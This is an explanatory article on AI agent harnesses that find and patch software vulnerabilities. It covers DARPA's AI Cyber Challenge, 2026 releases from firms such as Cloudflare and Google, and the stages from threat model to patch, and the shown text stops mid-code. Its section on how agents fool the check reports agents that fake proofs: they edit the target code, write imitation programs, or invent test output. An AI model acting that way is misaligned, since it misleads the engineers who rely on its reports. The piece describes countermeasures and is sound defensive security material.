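# AI agents that find software vulnerabilities: how they are built, why they are sandboxed, and who should have access

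## What is a vulnerability-finding harness?

A vulnerability-finding harness is the software around a language model that lets the model search source code for security flaws, test whether each suspected flaw is real and, in many designs, write a fix. The harness gives the model tools, splits up the work, keeps records and checks results. In May and June 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and Visa, published working examples for others to copy and change. Researchers had already been building autonomous bug-finders for about a decade, at first without language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from that older work.

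### Bugs, crashes and proof

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading private records or running commands on the owner's machine. Some vulnerabilities are mistakes of logic. For example, a web shop might check that a customer has logged in but not that the invoice they request is their own. An attacker could then read other customers' invoices while the shop appears to work normally.

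A memory bug makes a program read or write memory it should leave alone. These bugs are typical of C and C++, languages that give the programmer direct control of the computer's memory. Suppose an image viewer reserves 64 bytes for a caption, then copies in as many bytes as the image file's header specifies. If the header specifies 200, the viewer writes 136 bytes past the end, overwriting whatever is next in memory. Sometimes the operating system detects this and kills the program, which is a crash. Often nothing visible happens for a while. In bad cases, an attacker who chooses those 136 bytes can change what the program does next. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the internet infrastructure company's account of testing AI models on its own code, notes that newer languages such as Rust rule out these errors when the program is compiled, but a great deal of important software is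 still in C.

Memory errors that don't cause an immediate crash are hard to find, so developers build test copies of their programs with AddressSanitizer. This compiler feature adds checks around memory accesses. When it detects a bad access, it stops the program immediately and reports where in the code the access happened. This is useful for an AI system because the report is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment of the code.

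Fuzzing supplies the bad inputs. *ClusterFuzzLite* (Metzman, 2021), a Google announcement of a free fuzzing tool, describes the method as feeding unexpected or random data into a program, which catches bugs that careful manual checks miss. A modern fuzzer runs the viewer repeatedly on mangled pictures, keeps any picture that reaches new code, and mangles that one further. But random data seldom gets past a strict file format, and a fuzzer that waits for crashes will miss the web shop's invoice problem. Somebody also has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test. (Engineers often call this a fuzzing harness, an older and separate use of the word.) *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Betz and Shah, 2026), written by two people who lead security work at Google Cloud, calls writing and maintaining these programs a frequent engineering bottleneck.

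A proof of concept is an input or test that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. For the image viewer, it is the malformed picture. For the web shop, it could be a short test that logs in as one customer and retrieves another's invoice. Google's *Mantis Skills*, the guide to the company's published harness, warns that a reproduced flaw may not be exploitable in every setting, and that failing to reproduce a flaw does not prove it is a false alarm.

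### Why one chat session is not enough

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, running commands and reading the results until it finishes a task. Pasting a function into a chatbot and asking what is wrong with it involves only one prompt and one response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, makes the same distinction and criticizes researchers for using the word "agent" inconsistently. An agent looking for a flaw might read a file, form a guess, compile and run a test, and revise the guess when the test fails. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor already work this way, so the obvious plan is to give one access to a repository (a project's store of code) and ask it to find vulnerabilities.

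Prompting a model directly is a fine first step. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) tells developers who have never tried it that a short prompt to a reasonably good model, with a hint about where to look, can work surprisingly well. Problems arise when someone wants the whole codebase examined.

Cloudflare first tried the obvious plan, and the agent produced findings but left most of the code unexamined. Cloudflare estimates that a single session can usefully examine perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository before filling the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The coding agent then compresses earlier material to make room, and can lose discoveries from the first hour. The figure is an engineer's rough estimate, but even if it were ten times too low, 99 percent of the code would remain unexamined.

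A larger context window would help only partly, because the work consists of many separate investigations, which fit poorly in one session. A human researcher picks one feature and one kind of flaw, such as command injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command on the machine. The researcher investigates it thoroughly, then starts again somewhere else, thousands of times. A coding agent follows one line of thought at a time, so it suits someone building a feature or a researcher who already has a lead.

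Many coding agents can start helper sessions, or subagents, but Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) argues that these are not enough because there are hundreds of investigations, and they have to continue beyond any single run. Cloudflare started with about 450 lines of written instructions for a coding agent, covering one repository per session. A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and it tended to find the simpler ones. A dropped connection could erase hours of work. The session also could not see other repositories, which matters when a flaw is in a shared library and an attacker can reach it only through a program that uses the library.

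A harness stores an agent's memory outside the model. Cloudflare's harness writes every finding to a database as it arrives, so a crash loses only the task in progress, and it gives each agent a job small enough to use less than a quarter of its context window. Around fifty agents typically search at once. Ordinary code, rather than a model, handles much of the bookkeeping. Other harnesses follow roughly the same path, from a threat model (a statement of who the attacker is, what they control and which boundaries matter) through discovery and verification to triage and patching.

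### The AI Cyber Challenge

Most of these parts existed before 2026. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016 in which teams built programs that attacked and defended other programs without human help. They worked on compiled software for an operating system built for the contest. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects in C and Java and added language models. The competing entries were called cyber reasoning systems. They autonomously find a flaw, prove it with an input that triggers it, and repair it.

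In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' records. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. Forty-two teams entered and seven got through the semifinal in August 2024. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The scored round contained 48 challenges with 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on historical ones, so that a model could not simply reproduce the answers from its training data. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two, on the reasoning that a patch saves developers more work than a proof.

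Five of the seven teams combined fuzzing with language models that looked for flaws directly. The fuzzers gave the models inputs to start from, and the models usually wrote short Python scripts to generate inputs that got the fuzzers past strict file formats. The designs otherwise had little in common. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, broke the problem into small fixed steps and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, left as much of the work as possible to agents.

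DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (8 August 2025) reports the results of the competition's final. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Of the 63 planted flaws, the seven systems together found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent at the semifinal. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63. The average cost was about $152 per task.

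These percentages pool seven different systems, so no single one did as well. The conditions also favoured fuzzing, because the organisers excluded five projects that had no fuzz targets from the scoring. The teams also found 18 flaws in the same software that nobody had planted. These are probably better evidence that the approach works on ordinary code. The teams supplied patches for 11 such flaws.

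All seven teams released their systems as open source, but hardly anyone else could run them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) examined the seven codebases to find out why. Each system depended on the cloud environment that the organisers had set up for the contest and had since shut down, although four teams had published a standalone version or a guide to running theirs locally. The winner's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own version of the same infrastructure, such as spending limits and an environment for testing patches. Combining the best fuzzer from one system with the best patcher from another therefore meant rebuilding one inside the other.

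Chin and colleagues built the OSS-CRS framework in response. It runs one or more of these systems on local machines, each in its own containers (isolated groups of processes that share the host machine's kernel), and passes inputs, proofs and patches between them. It also caps what each system may spend on language models, because an uncontrolled run can cost more than $1,000 an hour. A target project only needs to be in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, which more than 1,000 projects already use. The group moved Atlantis to the framework, ran it on eight of those projects and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. The trial was small, with one system and eight projects, and Atlantis came from the group's own university, but it does show that the winning techniques work without the contest's cloud.

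### What companies published in 2026

The harnesses that companies released later are much lighter. Several consist largely of skills, written instructions that a coding agent loads when needed. The agent already on a developer's machine can therefore do the work that Atlantis spread over 20 virtual machines.

Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* was the first in a series of harness releases. Context Studios' *Security Harnesses, Not Vibes* dates the web-hosting company's announcement to 4 May. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* covered the release by Hadrian, a Dutch security firm, on 25 May. Anthropic published *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide with code attached, two days later. In June, *Visa Releases Its AI-Powered Cyber Defense System to Open Source* (Taneja and Kumaraswamy, 2026) announced the Visa Vulnerability Agentic Harness (VVAH), and Cloudflare and Google followed later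 that month. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026) describes how Google's harness divides its stages between cheaper and stronger models.

| Publisher | Date (2026) | What it released | What it held back | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 4 May | deepsec, a command-line harness with a plugin system | Nothing announced | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5; also works with the "cyber" versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |
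| Hadrian | 25 May (press report) | OpenHack, a set of agents and tools that keeps its state in plain files | Nothing announced | Whatever runs in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or a custom runner |
| Anthropic | 27 May | Skills for interactive use and a demo harness for autonomous scanning, with gVisor as its sandbox | Nothing announced | Claude Opus |
| Visa | 10 June | VVAH, with repair and validation steps added later | The announcement covers the harness, not the whole in-house test suite around it | Several models in the in-house suite; no list for VVAH |
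| Cloudflare | 18 June | The security-audit skill from which its harness grew | The full harness, which it hoped to release later | Any |
| Google | By 29 June | The core skills of Mantis | A fuller version that runs internally | Any, through a coding agent; lighter models for simple stages |

The fourth column matters to anyone evaluating these tools. Betz and Shah say that Google protects its customers with a fuller version of Mantis than the public one, and Cloudflare developed the system behind its reported results from the skill it published. Testing the public code would therefore reveal little about how well either company's internal system performs, and the companies' own figures don't guarantee that a new user will get similar results from the public code.

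None of the six requires a restricted model. Vercel reports that refusals by ordinary models are not a problem for its prompts. Hadrian's chief executive, Rogier Fischer, told Help Net Security that OpenHack's discoveries prove security teams "don't need Mythos", referring to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was then offering by invitation to companies such as Cloudflare and Visa. Fischer has a product to promote, and the article contains no side-by-side test.

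Visa calls VVAH a "reference implementation", which in software means an example to read and adapt rather than a product its maker will support. Google is the most explicit about this. Its guide describes the skills as a starting point, for demonstration only, and says they are not intended for production use and are not an officially supported product. Adopters have to supply whatever is particular to their own software, and Google recommends adding internal documentation, coding standards and build systems. Anthropic includes a skill for adapting its harness to a new environment. Vercel suggests that users run a first scan and then ask their coding agent to write new search patterns from the results. It did something similar when it wrote a custom scanner for every login path in its own code, and it warns that libraries and frameworks would probably need their own prompts.

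The work needed to build a harness depends on how much it is meant to do. Cloudflare took about six weeks to go from its first skill to a scanner that covered 128 repositories, and its engineers already knew their own systems well. It recommends that others start with the skill, improve the prompts until they find real bugs, and add a new stage only when its absence slows the work.

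## How does the loop find and confirm a bug?

Anthropic divides the work into six steps: write a threat model, build a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or damage), discover candidate flaws, verify them, triage them and patch them. A team usually does the first two once per codebase and returns to them when the system changes. The other four form a loop, which Anthropic suggests running several times at the start because a model's results vary from run to run and later runs tend to produce fewer but more complex findings.

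Cloudflare and Google draw the boundaries between stages in different places. The table covers the path from threat model to severity rating.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Cloudflare | Google's Mantis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Code, design documents, past flaws, what the owners know | A file listing entry points, trusted inputs and boundaries | Recon | History, architecture and threat-model skills |
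| Splitting the code | Threat model and code | A queue of narrow tasks | Recon, then Gapfill | Strategist agent |
| Discovery | One task, the code, tools | Suspected flaws, with a proof where possible | Hunt | Research agents |
| Verification | The finding or proof, and the code | Confirmed, rejected or unproven findings | Validate, then Judgment | Reviewer and critic agents, then reproduction |
| Removing duplicates | Findings from all agents | One record per underlying mistake | Dedup, in both of its systems | Deduplicator, before review |
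| Severity rating | Distinct findings, threat model, facts about deployment | A ranked list | Trace and Judgment | Calibrate skill |

An invented program makes the stages easier to follow. A website lets anyone upload an address book, and a program written in C imports it. Each record in the file begins with a number giving the length of a name, followed by the name itself. The importer's parser reserves 16 bytes and copies as many bytes as the number specifies:

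```c
char name[16];
memcpy(name, record->data, record->length);
```

The code has a bug that nobody knows about when the loop starts. As in the image viewer described earlier, it doesn't check the length before writing, so a record with a length of 24 makes it write 8 bytes past the end of the buffer.

### The threat model

According to Anthropic, the most common cause of false positives is that the model misjudges which inputs the owners trust. Suppose the importer also copies a site title from its configuration file, again without checking the length. The code for the two copies looks almost identical, but only an administrator can edit the configuration file. An administrator already controls the program, so the owners would dismiss a report about the title. An agent with only the source code would probably report both copies. It could also mistake the upload page for an internal tool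 and fail to report the copy of the name.

A threat model records these facts. Anthropic has the AI model draft one from the material a new security engineer would get on the first day, such as architecture documents, the project's change history and past vulnerabilities. The AI model then interviews someone who knows the system, using four questions from the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we doing about it, and did we do a good job? The interview is optional, but it captures what nobody wrote down. The file stays with the code, and agents read it before they search for bugs and again when they rate findings.

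Past vulnerabilities can also help an agent find new ones. One team that worked with Anthropic condensed hundreds of earlier security fixes into short descriptions of typical mistakes. It then asked the model whether each fix was complete and whether the developers had applied it everywhere. This turned up three exploitable flaws in an hour.

Two other teams gave Anthropic figures on false positives. One found that on systems with a well-defined threat model, the model's findings "were exploitable 90 percent of the time". The other, scanning a large project, had a false positive rate of 40 percent. These figures are reports from individual teams, not results of controlled experiments. A write-up of a talk by Anthropic's Eugene Yan includes the same caveat about the 90 percent figure, and Yan suggests aiming for above 75 percent. A team with good documentation may well also have tidier code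 and more careful reviewers, so the 90 percent figure can't be attributed to the threat model alone.

The team behind the 40 percent figure had reproducible findings with working proofs of concept, but the developers who owned the code rejected them because the bugs did not fit the project's threat model. In this field, then, "false positive" can mean either that the bug doesn't exist or that it exists but the owners have good reason not to care. Running a proof of concept helps with the first problem but does almost nothing for the second.

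Cloudflare reports that as its Recon agents supplied better context, the share of findings that failed the first validation fell from 40 to 11 percent. A more lenient validator would produce the same drop, so the drop alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the share of findings that Cloudflare classes as high-integrity rose from 35 to 58 percent over the same period, which makes the improvement more believable.

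Companies disagree about whether a person should approve the threat model. Cloudflare's Recon agent writes it on its own, starting from about ten built-in classes of attack and inventing new ones for a particular repository if needed. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes a harness at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, that pauses after this stage until a consultant has checked the threat model in text and as a diagram. Manual approval is slow across a hundred repositories, but a mistake in the threat model misleads every later agent, and those agents would struggle to notice it because they all rely on the same file.

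### Splitting the code

Some of the teams Anthropic worked with tried to find more bugs by running more agents, but the returns soon diminished. One team got "tons of issues", most of them duplicates. Agents with the same instructions and code tend to find the same shallow bugs. Anthropic therefore recommends first dividing the system by component, endpoint or attack surface and assigning one agent to each part. It also recommends a last pass over the whole system, using the findings from each part, since some flaws exist only between components.

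Cloudflare divides the work by area of code and class of attack. It found that a model told to find vulnerabilities in a repository wanders, while a model told to look for command injection in one function, and given the trust boundary and earlier coverage, produces something closer to a researcher's work. The harness tracks coverage in a grid of code areas and attack classes, and the Gapfill stage queues another search wherever coverage looks thin. This counteracts the models' tendency to drift toward the kinds of attack that have already worked.

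Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a simpler way to divide the work. Each job in Mozilla's harness gets one target file and runs on its own temporary virtual machine. In the core instruction, Mozilla tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. Engineers choose the targets using both their own judgment and automated signals.

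To choose targets without reading every file in full, Mantis summarizes each file, then each directory, and finally the whole repository. Betz and Shah say this cuts the amount of text the models process by more than 85 percent. The strategist agent uses the high-level structure, the threat model and a map of dependencies to write a prioritized list of investigations. Research agents then open the source files themselves. The summaries save money, but a detail they omit may never reach the strategist.

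Ordinary program analysis can also do much of the splitting without a model. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source harness that extracts every function in a repository and records which functions call which. It identifies the functions that accept outside input, follows the calls from there, and drops every function it can't reach. For OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, this reduced 15,232 functions to 390. A model then explored those and classed 49 as exposed to attack, so the expensive analysis covered about three functions in every thousand.

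The filter saves a lot of work, but if the program analysis misses an entry point, no model ever reads the code behind it. OpenAnt recognizes entry points partly by patterns common in web frameworks, an approach that is reasonable for web applications but less clearly suited to a C library. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced a harness codenamed MDASH. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), a newer version of MDASH is better at recognizing entry points that maintainers have defined outside the main code, such as fuzz targets.

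For the address-book importer, the upload handler is the entry point. It calls the record parser, which copies the name. The filter therefore keeps the parser, and one agent is assigned to look for memory errors in it, with a note that strangers control the file.

### Discovery

At this stage, Anthropic advises telling the model why the team is scanning and what a useful finding looks like, then letting it choose the method. When Anthropic used long checklists, the model found fewer novel bugs. Yan often cuts prompts by about half when a more capable model arrives. Cloudflare's narrow tasks are compatible with this advice, since they specify where to look and what kind of flaw to look for, but not how to investigate. Mandiant gives its agents more detailed instructions. Its consultants have written rules for particular languages, frameworks and types of vulnerability, which the harness adds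 to the agents' instructions so that they catch flaws they would otherwise miss. None of the three companies reports a side-by-side test, so the best amount of instruction is still a matter of opinion.

There is more agreement that finders should be able to run code. Cloudflare says the biggest jump in quality came when it gave its Hunters, the agents that search for bugs, an isolated place to compile and crash programs. One penetration-testing team that worked with Anthropic let its agent send requests to a running application and read the traffic logs, and the agent's true positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent, though Anthropic gives no sample size. Anthropic recommends offering the model traditional scanners, but Cloudflare's Hunters never used Semgrep, a common one, in a month of runs. They read and ran the code instead. The tool they used most was a "wishlist" where an agent can request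 something it lacks, such as a virtual machine with a different operating system.

In the running example, the agent notices that the length comes straight from the file, while the buffer holds 16 bytes. It builds the importer with AddressSanitizer, writes an address book containing one record of length 24, and runs the import. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the copy and reports a write past the end of a 16-byte buffer, along with the source line and the calls that led there. The agent files a finding with the location, the test file and the report.

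Most findings are less solid. Cloudflare observed that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" far outnumbered firm ones. Projects in C and C++ gave more false positives than projects in memory-safe languages. Betz and Shah put the true positive rate of naive AI scanning below 7 percent, though they don't explain how Google measured it. Cloudflare deliberately accepts a lot of this noise because a minor flaw can become serious when combined with another.

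A harness can also miss bugs without any sign of failure. Some model providers occasionally return an error message as ordinary text with a success code. Cloudflare's orchestrator treated these replies as completed tasks that had found no bugs. The company now classifies the text of each reply, and its harness automatically repeats any hunt that finds nothing.

### Verification

A finder should report anything that might be a flaw, including unlikely candidates, while a verifier should confirm only flaws that an attacker could really use. An agent that does both jobs can apparently be too strict or too lenient. When Anthropic asked one agent to do both, it discarded real flaws that a separate verifier would have confirmed. At Cloudflare, finders instead confidently approved everything they had produced. Both companies concluded that a different agent should do the checking.

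Anthropic's verifier starts in a fresh container, with no shared files and no access to the finder's conversation. It receives only the codebase and either the written finding or the proof of concept, because a model that reads a persuasive argument may simply agree with it. Anthropic tells the verifier to assume the finding is false and look for whatever would make it false, such as a length check earlier in the program or code that no input can reach. For the importer, the verifier would trace the path from the upload page to the copy, looking for anything that limits the length to 16. Finding no such limit, it would run the test file on its own build and get the same AddressSanitizer report.

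The written finding still has to be specific. When Microsoft examined MDASH's failures on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, it found a case where the finder had correctly identified a use of memory after the program had released it, but described it only as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The verifier found no such path and rejected a real bug. A newer model named the line that called the cleanup function, which gave the verifier a path to follow. The finder should therefore pass on its claim and evidence, but not its train of thought. For example, "A record of length 24 reaches this line with no check on the way" is a better finding than "The name copy may overflow."

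Cloudflare's validator cannot file findings of its own and can only disprove existing ones. Surviving findings then go to a separate validation system that runs on a different model, on the theory that two models with different training are less likely to share a blind spot. This is plausible, but Cloudflare doesn't report how much changing the model helps by itself.

Other harnesses use several checkers. Anthropic suggests a majority vote among independent verifiers if a single verifier accepts too many findings. In MDASH, agents called debaters argue for and against each finding, which becomes more credible if they cannot refute it. Mandiant runs several validators at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. Another agent then weighs their verdicts and can confirm a hypothesis, declare it disproven, or reject it because it does not fit the threat model. A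 consultant reproduces each confirmed finding by hand.

OpenAnt's verifier plays a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator password or server access. It must try several approaches before it gives up, because early versions followed only one line of attack and missed real flaws. It must also show harm to someone other than the attacker. The browser restriction makes sense for a web application but is harder to justify for a library like OpenSSL, because attackers can send it any bytes they like.

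Mantis runs two checks before reproduction. The reviewer uses rules to filter out likely false positives, and the critic removes flaws that would not matter in production. According to InfoQ, Google warns against making the reviewer's filter too broad, because a harness that treats low-risk findings as false will lose real vulnerabilities.

### How much verification helps

Across the teams Anthropic worked with, adding an adversarial verifier roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings. When teams also required the verifier to build a working proof of concept, false positives fell to near zero. Anthropic does not say how many teams or findings these estimates cover, and no controlled test compared the same findings with and without each step. One team had a false positive rate of 40 percent despite working proofs, so "near zero" probably means that the bugs were real and exploitable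 in the test environment. A system's owners may consider that only part of what they need to know.

An academic study, *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a controlled test. It used 192 bug reports from seven large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, half of them true and half false. Each system had to produce a valid proof or declare that it could not, and the researchers checked every proof by hand. Claude Code and Codex, working as ordinary coding agents, nearly always produced something that looked like a proof, and they failed to reject 96 and 85 percent of the false reports, respectively.

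AnyPoC used the same two models but split the job among three agents. An analyzer reads the code and checks the report's facts, a generator builds and runs a proof, and a checker reruns the proof in a fresh workspace without the generator's context. This setup rejected 85 percent of the false reports with Claude's model and 96 percent with OpenAI's. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may fake fewer proofs.

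The choice of reports somewhat favoured AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false ones during earlier use. But the selection clearly doesn't explain all of its advantage. People had submitted the other 48 false reports to the projects, whose developers turned them down. AnyPoC rejected 40 of these with one model and 47 with the other, while the plain agents rejected 3 and 8.

AnyPoC's strictness also led it to reject some real bugs: 28 of the 96 true reports with Claude's model and 33 with OpenAI's. The plain agents rejected only 2 and 9, but many of their proofs for the remaining true reports were invalid, so AnyPoC still produced more valid proofs (62 against 43, and 61 against 47). AnyPoC cost about twice as much per report. When the researchers spent a similar amount by running Claude Code twice, they got 56 valid proofs among 366 candidates, compared with AnyPoC's 62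 among 82. For a team that has to inspect every candidate, this difference probably matters more than the model bill.

AnyPoC did most of its filtering before it ran anything. On average, the analyzer accounted for 72 percent of the rejected false reports, the generator for 21 percent and the final checker for 7 or 8 percent. A careful second reading takes little compute and removes most of the false reports, and running the proof deals with the more convincing ones that remain.

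A system that strictly requires proof can miss real vulnerabilities. MDASH failed on 52 of the CyberGym vulnerabilities. Its scan missed 8, its validator wrongly rejected 10, and it could not build a working proof for the other 34, often because the target accepted only complicated files, such as fonts or video, or because the software was slow to build. Microsoft says proof is also the main bottleneck in real use.

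Harnesses differ in how they handle unproven findings. Anthropic lets finders report them with a label. Cloudflare says it treats a finding without a working proof as fake, although its accounts include a category for plausible findings that still need manual reproduction. Korda and Evron keep separate results for a test that confirms a flaw, fails to reproduce it, runs into a defence, is inconclusive or breaks. The separate labels are useful because a broken build doesn't show whether the bug exists.

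### How agents fool the check

An agent that must prove a bug exists has a reason to fake the proof. Cloudflare has seen agents edit the source code so that an exploit works, then report the bug they created. Suppose the importer also reads a street address and does check its length. An agent could delete the check, compile the program and submit a genuine AddressSanitizer report about a flaw that isn't in the version people use.

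Other false proofs don't change the target's source code. Zhao and colleagues found standalone programs that imitate the target without running its code. In the running example, an agent might write a ten-line program that copies 24 bytes into a 16-byte buffer. AddressSanitizer would report an overflow in the agent's program, not in the target. An agent might also call the copying function directly, bypassing a check that every real upload has to pass. Some proofs stop on an unrelated error, and some agents invent the output of a test they never ran. Cloudflare also found tests that proved only the obvious, such as that a function designed to execute commands does so.

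The basic countermeasure is to run the proof again on code the finder could not change. Cloudflare requires every proof to be a test that runs against the original codebase. Ordinary code, not a model, first checks that the files and paths in the finding exist and that the test and the proposed patch parse correctly. In AnyPoC, before running anything, the checker writes down what output would demonstrate the bug. It then relies on its own results, even if they differ from the generator's logs. In the example of the doctored address check, the rerun would finish normally and the finding would fail.

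Rerunning a proof does not catch a crash in the wrong place. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a system for Java programs, records which lines execute during a test. When it has traced a suspected flaw to a particular line, it accepts a proof only if the run reaches that line. Otherwise, it tells the agent that the run missed the line, and the agent tries again until its attempts run out. For the importer, AddressSanitizer's report already gives the line of the crash, so a harness could compare it with the line in the finding. This check wouldn't show whether the input was realistic, which AnyPoC's checker has to judge separately.

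A threat model helps exclude proofs that run correctly but don't show a real vulnerability. Cloudflare's Hunters must describe the attacker and the boundary the flaw crosses before they can file a finding, and the order of the fields in the report enforces this. This rules out reports that, for example, a user with permission to write to a database can write to it.

Mozilla makes an exception to the ban on editing source code. Firefox displays web pages in a restricted process, so that an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. To test for such escapes, the model may edit only the Firefox code that runs inside that process. These edits are allowed because Mozilla's threat model includes an attacker who has already taken over the process and could make the same changes.

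The test environment can also mislead an honest agent. One of Anthropic's partner teams received a finding about an older version of a library than the one the team used. The agent had downloaded the older version during the scan, and an engineer noticed only by reading the transcript. The team now builds its containers with the same library versions that its production system uses, so that the finder and verifier examine the code an attacker would face.

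### Removing duplicates

Parallel agents will report the same mistake more than once. In the running example, three agents file reports that one fix would resolve. The first reports the copy at line 212 of the parser, and the second reports the missing length check at line 209. The third, working on the website's preview feature, reports that the feature crashes when it opens the same kind of file.

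Anthropic starts with a rule that needs no model. It merges findings in the same file and category if they are within ten lines of each other, so the findings at lines 209 and 212 become one. A model then applies qualitative rules to the remaining findings. Findings that describe the same cause in different words are duplicates, and so are reports of one flaw from several places that call the faulty code. The preview report is therefore merged with the others. Two independent bugs in one function stay separate, as do missing checks that each need their own fix.

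The simple rule can merge two bugs that need separate fixes. If the parser also copied a telephone number without a check six lines further down, the rule would count both copies as one bug. Harnesses that generate patches can catch this with another test that Anthropic mentions. They apply the fix for one finding and check whether it also stops the proofs of the others. With only the name copy fixed, the proof for the telephone number would still cause a crash. MDASH also groups findings by patch.

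Comparing every finding with every other takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 findings. This becomes a problem at Cloudflare's scale, so the company uses ordinary code to index findings by file, function, trust boundary and unusual words, and to draw up a short list of likely matches for each. An agent reads only the short list and decides whether one fix would close several findings. Each record also keeps a stable key across runs, so a bug that turns up again reopens its old entry.

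The best time to remove duplicates is less clear. Mantis does it before review, so it doesn't verify the same flaw several times. Anthropic does it afterwards, when a verifier has established what each finding is. MDASH does it between its debate and proof stages. Merging early saves more work, but a wrong merge at that point can lose a real bug by treating it as a duplicate of a false one before anyone has tested either.

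### Rating severity

Engineers have limited time to fix even confirmed bugs. Several of Anthropic's partner teams learned that product engineers stop trusting the reports when they receive many findings and most aren't exploitable. Repeated or exaggerated reports have a similar effect. Triage therefore ends with a severity rating, and many teams at first send engineers only the findings rated critical or high.

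Anthropic has the model answer six questions in writing before it chooses a rating. Otherwise the model tends to fix on the type of bug, call it critical and adjust its reasoning to fit. For the importer, the answers are short:

- An attacker can reach the code through the upload page.
- The attacker controls both the length and the bytes, and nothing alters them on the way.
- The bug needs no unusual setting or timing.
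- The website does not require a login for uploads.
- The flaw lets the attacker write to memory as well as read it.
- One process handles everyone's imports, so a crash affects all users.

Anthropic suggests starting at critical or high for a flaw that an unauthenticated remote attacker can trigger with no preconditions. The rating starts at medium if the attack has one or two preconditions or requires a login, and at low if it has three or more preconditions or works only from the machine itself. The importer's bug rates at least high. If the site accepted uploads only from logged-in customers, the same bug would rate medium.

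Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity when AddressSanitizer reports an out-of-bounds access or a similar memory error that normal browsing could trigger. It assumes that any such bug might be exploitable with enough effort. The importer's crash is therefore enough for this rating, and nobody has to work out what an attacker could do with the 8 extra bytes. This avoids the risk of wrongly declaring a bug harmless and leaves more time for finding and fixing others.

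Facts about deployment can change how severe a bug is, and they're often missing from the code. In Yan's example, an agent finds that an order service lets an attacker tamper with its database queries, and rates both the impact and the likelihood as high. A human reviewer keeps the impact rating but lowers the likelihood, because a firewall blocks this kind of attack and the service isn't on the internet. The faulty query still needs a fix. Yan would add the firewall to the threat model so that the next scan takes it into account.

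Cloudflare automates much of this research. Its Judgment agent searches the company's wiki, tickets and configuration to learn whether the vulnerable code runs in production and who owns it. It separates flaws an attacker could use now from real flaws that are currently out of reach. For a flaw in a shared library, a Tracer agent examines each program that uses the library and decides whether outside input can reach the bug. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage of its discovery harness because it identifies which flaws are vulnerabilities that someone can reach.

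Even with these precautions, a model's first rating is provisional. When Anthropic scanned open-source software, reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had initially rated high or critical. They still rated only 1,094 (62 percent) high or critical, according to the write-up of Yan's talk. An owner who receives a report of the importer's bug should therefore get the six answers and the test file along with the word "high", so that someone who knows the website can dispute any of them.

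## How does the loop write and check a patch?

A patch has to stop every input an attacker might send and still let ordinary users do what they did before. No single test can prove that it does both, though a single crashing input can prove that a bug exists. The loop therefore looks for ways each patch fails and keeps a patch only if it finds none.

Anthropic recommends writing a test first and confirming that it fails on the existing code. The model then makes the smallest change that removes the cause of the bug, without tidying the code around it, since a small patch is easier to review and less likely to add new bugs. Four checks follow, starting with the one that is easiest to run.

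| Check | Bad patches it catches | Bad patches it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The patched program builds and the new tests pass | Code that doesn't compile or fails its own test | Anything that satisfies a weak test |
| The original proof of concept stops working | Patches that have no effect on the bug | Patches that block only that input or that route |
| The old tests still pass | Patches that break a tested feature | Patches that break something nobody wrote a test for |
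| A fresh agent attacks the patched program and fails | Patches that leave another way to reach the bug | Patches that block legitimate use or leave a route the agent doesn't think of |

Rerunning the proof of concept is a simple step, but one penetration tester who worked with Anthropic got patches of inconsistent quality until the harness prompted the model to do it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can still pass the proof of concept, the old tests and a round of fuzzing while the bug remains reachable along a path that none of them takes. Expert reviewers usually notice this, but there are too few of them for the number of patches.

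### Fixing the address-book importer

The importer from the previous section copies a name of any length into a 16-byte buffer. The upload page and the preview feature both call the parser that makes the copy. The test file arrives through the upload page, so an agent might add a check there. It could instead add one in the parser:

```c
/* Narrow fix, in the upload handler */
if (longest_name(file) > 16)
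    return reject_upload();

/* Root-cause fix, in the parser */
if (record->length > sizeof name)
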